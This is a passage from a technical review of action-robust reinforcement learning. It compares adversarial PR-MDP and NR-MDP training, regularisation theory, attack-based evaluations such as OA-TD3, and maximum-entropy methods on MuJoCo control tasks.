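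Performance fell when the adversary had more updates, which Tessler and colleagues say is contrary to their theory. They give two possible reasons. The agent had fewer updates under the reversed schedule, because training lasted the same number of steps in both cases. A faster adversary may also have driven training towards a poor solution sooner.

The first reason could explain a large effect. If a ratio of 10:1 becomes 1:10 and the total number of updates stays the same, the agent's share of updates drops from 91% to 9%. A fairer comparison would continue the reversed schedule until the agent had received as many updates as before.

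The result does not contradict Proposition 1, which concerns exact solutions. The proposition does not establish how quickly gradient training approaches those solutions, or that two partly trained agents will perform equally well. For the NR-MDP, the drop is compatible with Proposition 4, but the smaller number of agent updates could equally have caused it.

### Did the adversary help the agent explore?

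The theory does not predict the robust agents' better performance without disturbances. By definition, no policy has a higher return in the original MDP than its optimal policy, so a robust agent can beat ordinary DDPG there only if DDPG has failed to find that policy. This does not explain why adversarial training came closer to it.

The adversary may have helped by making the agent explore more. On Hopper, the PR-MDP agent outperformed the baseline even without exploration noise of its own. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the adversary supplied enough noise for exploration.

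Over ten steps of a PR-MDP, the random draws let two deterministic policies produce up to 1,024 different sequences of choices. The NR-MDP has no such draws, so if both networks are deterministic and no noise is added, the executed action in a given state stays the same until the networks change. This difference fits the finding that the adversary's presence in the data mattered much more for the PR-MDP.

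The runs without noise show that the PR-MDP agent did not need another source of exploration, but not that exploration caused its advantage over DDPG, because the agent also had a different critic target. Collecting data without the adversary doesn't identify the cause either, since it removes both the exploration and the critic's examples of harmful actions.

Tessler and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary DDPG agent whose actions are replaced at random 10% of the time during training, which would be a useful control. If that agent performed as well as the PR-MDP agent, an adversary would not be needed to choose the replacement actions. Their baseline used parameter-space noise, which changes the policy slightly and consistently, whereas a replacement can make the robot do something completely different for one step.

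The number of updates could also have contributed. The published pseudocode updates the agent and the critic N times after every environment step, so N = 10 would mean ten times as many updates as in standard DDPG. Tessler and colleagues do not state how many updates the baseline received. But extra updates cannot be the whole explanation, because the NR-MDP agent also beat the baseline on most tasks with a ratio of 1:1.

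### Regularisation and uncertain rewards

The explanation that Tessler and colleagues put in their abstract is that action robustness acts as "implicit regularization". Regularisation means adding a penalty or restriction to training so that the result depends less on accidental features of the data. In reinforcement learning, it usually takes the form of a penalty Ω on the agent's action probabilities:

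v^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a) − Ω(π(· | s)).

A common choice of Ω is the negative entropy, which is lower for more random policies and so encourages the agent to keep trying different actions.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove an exact link between such penalties and robust MDPs. In their first case, the transitions are known but the rewards are uncertain. For each state, nature may add an error e(a) to the reward of every action a, with the errors drawn from a given set. A policy's worst-case value is then its value in the original MDP with the penalty

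Ω(π(· | s)) = max_e [ −Σ_a π(a | s) e(a) ],

which is the largest amount by which the errors can lower the agent's average reward in that state. If the squares of the errors may add up to at most c², the penalty has a simple form:

Ω(π(· | s)) = c ‖π(· | s)‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.

Suppose a one-step problem has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and c = 0.5. An agent that always takes the better action has a penalty of 0.5, because nature can put the whole error on that action, so its worst-case value is 0.5. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an average reward of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.354, because nature has to divide the error between the two actions. Its worst-case value is about 0.6, so regularisation favours the coin toss in this example.

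Conversely, Derman and colleagues construct reward sets that reproduce the usual entropy penalties, although these sets depend on the policy. A designer who uses such a penalty is therefore already preparing for a certain kind of reward error.

When the transitions are uncertain too, a second penalty appears that depends on the value function. If the sum of squared errors in a state is at most c² for the rewards and d² for the transitions, the total penalty becomes

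‖π(· | s)‖ (c + γ d ‖v‖).

Transition errors do more harm when the values are large, because a wrong next state then matters more. Derman and colleagues call an MDP with both penalties twice regularised. Their convergence proof allows only small transition errors. With γ = 0.99 and 25 states, d must be below about 0.002.

The formula's main practical benefit is speed, because it replaces a search for the worst model. On a 25-cell grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search, and both methods gave the same value. Derman and colleagues left neural networks and continuous control to later work.

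### Why the equivalence does not explain the gain

These theorems make it reasonable to call robust training a form of regularisation, but they do not explain why Tessler and colleagues' agents had better clean performance. In the two-action example, the coin raises the worst-case value from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the clean reward from 1 to 0.95. With exact calculations, a penalty can never raise the clean return of the best policy. Any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on imperfect training, which the theorems do not cover.

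The PR-MDP also falls outside the assumptions of Derman and colleagues. They let nature choose the reward and the transition separately, while in the PR-MDP a single adversary action determines both. The earlier rearrangement of its backup showed that the PR-MDP has its own penalty, equal to α times the gap in value between the agent's action and the worst one. This penalty depends on Q rather than on how random the policy is, so it does not regularise the policy as an entropy penalty does.

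A theorem by Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the penalty for uncertain transitions has to depend on the reward. If every state and action gives the same reward, the return is the same under all transition models, so the penalty must be zero. A penalty that depends only on the policy and the original transitions would then have to be zero for every other reward as well. The PR-MDP's penalty is also zero when the reward is constant, because all actions then have the same Q. An entropy bonus does not vanish in this case, so it cannot reproduce the worst case over a set of transition models.

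Ashlag and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that regularisation should normally protect clean performance. They chose the largest penalties that reduced it by less than 5%.

A more specific version of the regularisation argument, a conjecture that Tessler and colleagues did not test, is that the adversary offsets the tendency of DDPG's critic to overestimate the value of the agent's actions. Suppose that the critic's estimate for the agent's next action is 100, the true value is 95, and the adversary's action is worth 60. With α = 0.1, the PR-MDP target uses 96 instead of 100, which in this example cancels most of the error. The NR-MDP also lowers the target, by moving the next action in a harmful direction. This would explain why the NR-MDP agent improved even when it collected data alone. It fits the PR-MDP less well, because that agent lost its advantage in the same test although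 its target still included the adversary's action.

### Few runs and no new attacker

Five training runs per configuration are few for DDPG, whose results vary widely between runs. Running each policy for 100 episodes estimates that policy's return more precisely, but it does not reduce the differences between training runs. Ashlag and colleagues used 25 seeds and 200 episodes per policy.

DDPG dates from 2015, and later algorithms correct some of its weaknesses, including the overestimation described above. If adversarial training helped mainly by compensating for those weaknesses, it would help newer algorithms less. The deep-learning experiments in the 2019 paper all use DDPG, so they cannot test this.

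There is little independent support from the same setting. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an undated student project at the Technion, where Tessler, Efroni and Mannor worked, applied the idea to problems with discrete actions, including driving a car up a hill. The students report that the robust agent did better in a changed test environment, but they give no scores and selected their graphs from thousands.

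The most important omission from the experiments is a test against an attacker trained against the finished policy. An action-robust MDP is defined by its worst case, but the random actions and changed masses used in the tests are not chosen to do harm. In the earlier example with two routes, replacing 10% of actions at random gives the narrow route a value of 7 and the wide one 7.9. An adversary that replaces actions with the same probability lowers these values to 4 and 7.8. A test with random actions would make the routes look similar, although the narrow one is far more vulnerable to attack.

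Testing the agent against the adversary from training would not be sufficient either, because that adversary's gradient updates may have converged to a weak attack. A stricter test would hold the agent's policy fixed and train a new adversary until the agent's return stopped falling. The final return would still be only an upper bound on the worst-case value, because a stronger attack might exist.

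## Later tests with newer algorithms and stronger attacks

Nie and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025. They kept each trained policy fixed, trained a critic to find the perturbations that would lower the policy's return most, and measured the return under them. They compared their own OA-TD3 and OA-PPO with ordinary TD3 and PPO and with versions of both trained under random action noise. For TD3, they also included PR-MDP and NR-MDP training.

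All the attacks use the additive form, with ε = 0.15 for the four-legged Ant and 0.2 for Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d. There were four attacks:

- The random attack draws each perturbation uniformly between −ε and ε.
- The largest-step attack chooses −ε or ε at random.
- The ordinary-critic attack minimises the policy's ordinary Q-function, which assumes that nobody will interfere with later steps.
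- The worst-case-critic attack minimises Q_adv, which assumes that the attack will continue.

The worst-case critic learns from episodes run under its own attack, so its data include the states that the perturbations lead to. The attacker then searches for the worst perturbation δ with 30 gradient steps. The search can miss it, but this attack lowered the return more than the other three in every published comparison.

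### Returns under attack

Each method had at least ten training runs. The table gives average returns for the TD3 family, with the reported uncertainty for the strongest attack.

| Task | Training method | No attack | Random | Ordinary critic | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 ± 529 |
| Ant | TD3 with noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 3,283 | 2,130 ± 456 |
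| Ant | PR-MDP or NR-MDP | 705 | 439 | 184 | 56 ± 179 |
| Ant | OA-TD3 | 6,228 | 5,793 | 4,928 | 2,853 ± 383 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 1,938 | 740 ± 281 |
| Walker2d | TD3 with noise | 3,830 | 3,790 | 3,189 | 1,064 ± 384 |
| Walker2d | PR-MDP or NR-MDP | 2,616 | 2,571 | 2,389 | 1,070 ± 229 |
| Walker2d | OA-TD3 | 4,725 | 4,713 | 4,006 | 1,172 ± 317 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 1,110 | 621 ± 50 |
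| Hopper | TD3 with noise | 2,887 | 2,814 | 1,149 | 778 ± 152 |
| Hopper | PR-MDP or NR-MDP | 2,865 | 2,830 | 2,381 | 806 ± 170 |
| Hopper | OA-TD3 | 3,618 | 3,433 | 2,554 | 914 ± 147 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 5,984 | 2,941 ± 416 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 with noise | 11,167 | 10,485 | 6,379 | 2,902 ± 514 |
| HalfCheetah | PR-MDP or NR-MDP | 1,461 | 1,390 | 1,323 | 676 ± 348 |
| HalfCheetah | OA-TD3 | 12,088 | 11,036 | 7,786 | 3,228 ± 424 |

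Random perturbations barely affected TD3 on Walker2d, but adversarially chosen perturbations of the same maximum size cut its return by 81%. Tests with random disturbances like those used in 2019 would not have revealed this weakness.

OA-TD3 had the highest average in every column. If the ± figures are standard errors, as Nie and colleagues state for their PPO results, its lead over TD3 against the ordinary-critic attack was between 2.7 and 3.8 standard errors on all four tasks. Against the worst-case critic, the lead was 3.3 standard errors on Ant and 1.9 on Hopper, but only 1.0 on Walker2d and 0.5 on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, OA-TD3 lost a slightly larger share of its clean return than TD3 did, and it finished ahead only because its clean return was higher.

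The PPO results under the worst-case critic are similarly uneven:

| Task | PPO | PPO with noise | OA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −114 ± 217 | 58 ± 192 | 523 ± 210 |
| Walker2d | 1,319 ± 425 | 899 ± 73 | 1,936 ± 381 |
| Hopper | 1,473 ± 170 | 1,773 ± 192 | 2,575 ± 144 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from Hopper, where OA-PPO kept 75% of its clean return and PPO kept 46%. OA-PPO also had the best clean return on all three tasks.

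On Walker2d, Nie and colleagues tested an OA-TD3 policy trained with ε = 0.2 against worst-case-critic attacks of different strengths. The policy was well protected at a strength of 0.1, where it earned 4,099 compared with 2,492 for TD3, but not at the 0.2 it had trained for, where its return fell to 1,172. At 0.4 it earned 351.

One possible reason is that OA-TD3's worst-case critic must extrapolate, while the attacker's critic learns from attacked episodes. The agent's objective also gives substantial weight to clean performance. A designer who expects perturbations of a given size may need to train for larger ones. In a separate comparison on Walker2d, training with ε between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best against attacks of strength 0.2, and the larger values of ε did better against stronger attacks.

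### Noise, critics and gradient projection

The noise-trained agents are a control that the 2019 experiments lacked, although the noise was added to the actions instead of replacing them. Against the worst-case critic, training with noise alone gave TD3 about two thirds of OA-TD3's gain on Ant, three quarters on Walker2d and half on Hopper, though these shares are rough because the uncertainties are large. Noise gave no gain on HalfCheetah, and against the ordinary-critic attack it gave almost none on Hopper. Randomness therefore explains part of the robustness, and how much depends on the task and the attack.

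Gradient projection, which removes the conflict between the clean and worst-case objectives, also helped. Without it, OA-TD3's return under the ordinary-critic attack fell from 2,554 to 1,025 on Hopper, slightly below plain TD3, but only from 4,006 to 3,940 on Walker2d. The worst-case critic was evidently useful without projection on Walker2d, but not on Hopper.

For PPO, Nie and colleagues replaced the worst-case critic in the agent's objective with an ordinary one. This change lowered the return on Hopper under the strongest attack from 2,575 to 1,852, still above PPO's 1,473. The appendix's formula for this variant still uses the worst-case critic to choose the perturbation, so the comparison may understate how much that critic contributes.

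In a small maze task, the agent controls the forces on a ball and receives a reward of 200 when the ball comes within half a metre of a goal. TD3 found a path close to the walls, where a perturbed force could cause a collision. OA-TD3 stayed farther from the walls, much as the agents in the cliff experiments stayed away from the cliff.

Stopping OA-TD3's training once it matches TD3's clean return removes most of its extra training time. It reached that return in 425,000 to 501,000 steps instead of a million.

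### How PR-MDP and NR-MDP training fared

The PR-MDP and NR-MDP agents earned more than TD3 under both critic-based attacks on Walker2d and Hopper. On Ant and HalfCheetah they barely learned the task, with 13% and 15% of TD3's clean return. Without disturbances, both kinds of agent had beaten ordinary DDPG on most tasks in 2019, but in these tests they earned less than TD3 on all four. The adversary may have mainly compensated for DDPG's weaknesses, though other differences between the experiments could also explain the change.

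Nie and colleagues trained the PR-MDP and NR-MDP agents with the settings recommended in 2019, which Tessler and colleagues had tuned on Hopper. The agents also came closest to TD3 on Hopper, with 91% of its clean return. OA-TD3, by contrast, used separate ε and ω values for each task. It is also unclear whether the PR-MDP and NR-MDP agents used TD3 or the original DDPG, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversary.

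On three of the tasks, an NR-MDP agent may also have faced perturbations twice as large as in training, because the recommended α for the NR-MDP was 0.1 and the attacks had ε = 0.2.

Each entry in the table is the higher of the PR-MDP and NR-MDP scores for that task and attack. This favours the baseline, but a row can combine one agent's clean return with the other's attacked return, so the table does not show how much either agent lost under attack.

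*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) also warns that an NR-MDP agent may adapt to one particular adversary. If a deterministic adversary always pushes left in a certain state, the agent never has to handle a push to the right there. Training against several adversaries is meant to prevent this.

### Noisy updates with and without an adversary

Kamalaruban and colleagues had already tested a change to the training algorithm in 2020. They trained NR-MDP agents with α = 0.1 on eight MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per task. One version used the noisy, averaged updates described earlier, while the baselines used ordinary gradient or extra-gradient updates. The main tests changed the robots' mass and friction and did not include an attacker.

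They report that the noisy updates were more robust than both baselines, including on InvertedPendulum, where action-robust training had failed in 2019. The tuning somewhat favoured their method, because for each task they chose the best of 24 exploration settings for the noisy version but the best of only six for each baseline. If the settings made no difference and single runs had a standard deviation of 500 points, the best of 24 five-run averages would exceed the best of six by about 150 points by chance.

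A smaller experiment tested replaced actions directly. The agent moved along a line from −10 to 10, by at most 1 per step, and its reward rose and fell with its position. A uniformly random move replaced the agent's chosen move with probability ρ. Training used ρ = 0.2, and the tests used values from 0 to 0.4. Noisy updates did better than the baselines with and without an NR-MDP adversary.

On the MuJoCo tasks, Kamalaruban and colleagues report that agents trained without an adversary, using ordinary DDPG with a single noisy step per update, were about as robust as, or more robust than, agents trained against an adversary with ordinary gradients. However, the tests mostly concern mass and friction, so they don't establish that noisy updates protect against deliberately chosen actions.

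### Entropy in place of an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied another way to do without an adversary. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, of which SAC is an example, adds an entropy bonus with weight λ to the reward:

J(π) = E[ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t) + λ H(π(· | s_t)) ) ].

H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. The paper writes the weight λ as α, but this weight is unrelated to the adversary's strength.

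The earlier two-route example illustrates how the bonus can make an agent cautious. The calculation is not from the paper. In the last step, the best value of a state including the bonus is

λ log Σ_a exp( r(s, a) / λ ).

With λ = 1, the narrow route is worth 10.00 and the wide one 8.13, so the agent prefers the narrow route. With λ = 5, the narrow route is still worth 10.00, but the wide one is worth 10.57 because both of its actions are acceptable and the agent can collect the bonus for choosing between them. If the designer then makes the agent take its most probable action in each state, it follows the wide route and goes forward, as the PR-MDP agent does at α = 0.1. The agent prefers the wide route only when λ is above about 4.2.

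However, the bonus depends on how many good actions a state offers and hardly at all on how bad the others are. If the penalty for falling were 500 instead of 50, the narrow route would still have a value of 10.00 for the maximum-entropy agent, because it almost never moves sideways there. In the PR-MDP with α = 0.1, the route's value would drop from 4 to −41.

Eysenbach and Levine also present a general guarantee. For episodes of T steps with positive rewards, they claim that, with λ = 1,

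J under any model p̃ in a certain set ≥ T · exp( J in training with the reward r̄ ),

where r̄ = (1/T) log r + the entropy of the next state.

An agent trained on the logarithm of its reward should have a guaranteed minimum return when the environment changes. The logarithm makes the agent cautious, so a steady reward of 10 is worth as much to it as an even chance of 1 or 100, although the gamble pays 50.5 on average. The guarantee covers a set of environment models that do not make common transitions too unlikely. Eysenbach and Levine claim that this set grows with the policy's entropy, so a more random agent would be robust to more models.

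The inequality cannot be right as printed. A counterexample is a one-step episode in which every action earns 1, the agent chooses uniformly from an interval of length 2, and the next state is uniform on an interval of length 1. By the theorem's definitions, the unchanged training model belongs to the set. Under this model, J is 1 + log 2, or about 1.69, which is below the theorem's lower bound of 2.

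A weaker bound does follow from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

return under p̃ ≥ T · exp( average log reward in training − D ).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the transitions in training and those under p̃, summed over the episode. With 100 steps, a reward of 10 per step and D = 0.5, the guaranteed return is 607 out of 1,000. This bound doesn't include the policy's entropy, so it doesn't explain why randomness should help.

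The bound is also of little use against an action adversary. In a PR-MDP whose rewards depend only on the state, D is at most −T log(1 − α), which multiplies the guarantee by (1 − α)^T. This factor is the probability that the adversary never acts. At α = 0.1, it is 35% over ten steps and 0.003% over a hundred. In an NR-MDP with deterministic physics, any perturbation that changes the next state makes D infinite and the guarantee zero.

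The case for maximum-entropy training therefore rests on experiments. Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with DDPG, PR-MDP and NR-MDP training on benchmark tasks from 2019 with changed masses, using five seeds and 30 test episodes per policy. They concluded that SAC with a large entropy bonus was at least competitive with the action-robust methods. SAC is also simpler because it trains no second policy, though the designer has to choose λ instead of α.

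SAC's advantage could come from its being a newer algorithm than DDPG. Separate experiments tested this by giving the action-robust agents larger networks, more exploration noise or a second critic. None of the changes helped much overall, although the PR-MDP agent with larger networks became the best method on Hopper for heavy robots.

The second critic generally made the results worse. Eysenbach and Levine suspect that it weakened the adversary, which searched for actions where the lower of the two critics' estimates was small. One critic may underestimate the value of a harmless action, so taking the lower estimate, as TD3 does, can lead the adversary to choose that action. Action-robust training with a newer algorithm may therefore require separate critic rules for the two players.

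These comparisons changed the robots' masses, so they don't show how SAC would respond to perturbed actions. Eysenbach and Levine did test one deliberately harmful disturbance. A robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. But they compared it with an ordinarily trained agent rather than an action-robust one, and the attacker moved the hole instead of changing the motor commands.

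Kamalaruban and colleagues found the opposite. Agents trained with a TD3 version of their NR-MDP method were more robust than SAC on every task except Walker. The two findings are compatible because the other study compared a large entropy bonus with agents built on DDPG, while Kamalaruban and colleagues used a stronger action-robust algorithm.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

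| Study | Base algorithm | Disturbance in training | Main disturbance in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | DDPG | PR-MDP or NR-MDP adversary | Random replacement, changed mass |
| Kamalaruban and colleagues | DDPG, TD3 | NR-MDP adversary, or none | Changed mass and friction |
| Eysenbach and Levine | SAC | None, only an entropy bonus | Changed mass |
| Nie and colleagues | TD3, PPO | Worst-case critic with additive bound ε | Four additive attacks |

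Two adversaries that change actions by the same average amount can still pose different problems. Suppose a motor command is 1. A PR-MDP adversary with α = 0.1 can replace it with −1 on one step in ten, which changes the command by 0.2 per step on average. An additive adversary with ε = 0.2 can change it by 0.2 on every step. A robot might tolerate the small constant change but fall at the first full reversal, or it might tolerate occasional reversals but fall under the constant change. A2P, the adaptive method of Liu, Kuang and Wang, has no single strength to compare.

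The two studies' scores without disturbance differ for reasons unrelated to robustness. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained DDPG networks with 64 units per layer for 500,000 steps, while Nie and colleagues trained TD3 for twice as long. A higher return under disturbance in the second study could come entirely from the better algorithm or the longer training. Dividing each agent's return under disturbance by its return without disturbance doesn't solve this, because disturbances can do little to lower the return of an agent that has barely learned to move.

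The choice of attacker can affect scores more than any of these differences. With the same ε, the same TD3 policies on Walker2d scored 3,925 under random perturbations, 3,581 under the largest random steps, 1,938 against the ordinary critic and 740 against the worst-case critic. If one paper tested only random perturbations and another used the worst-case critic, identical policies would appear to differ in robustness by a factor of five.
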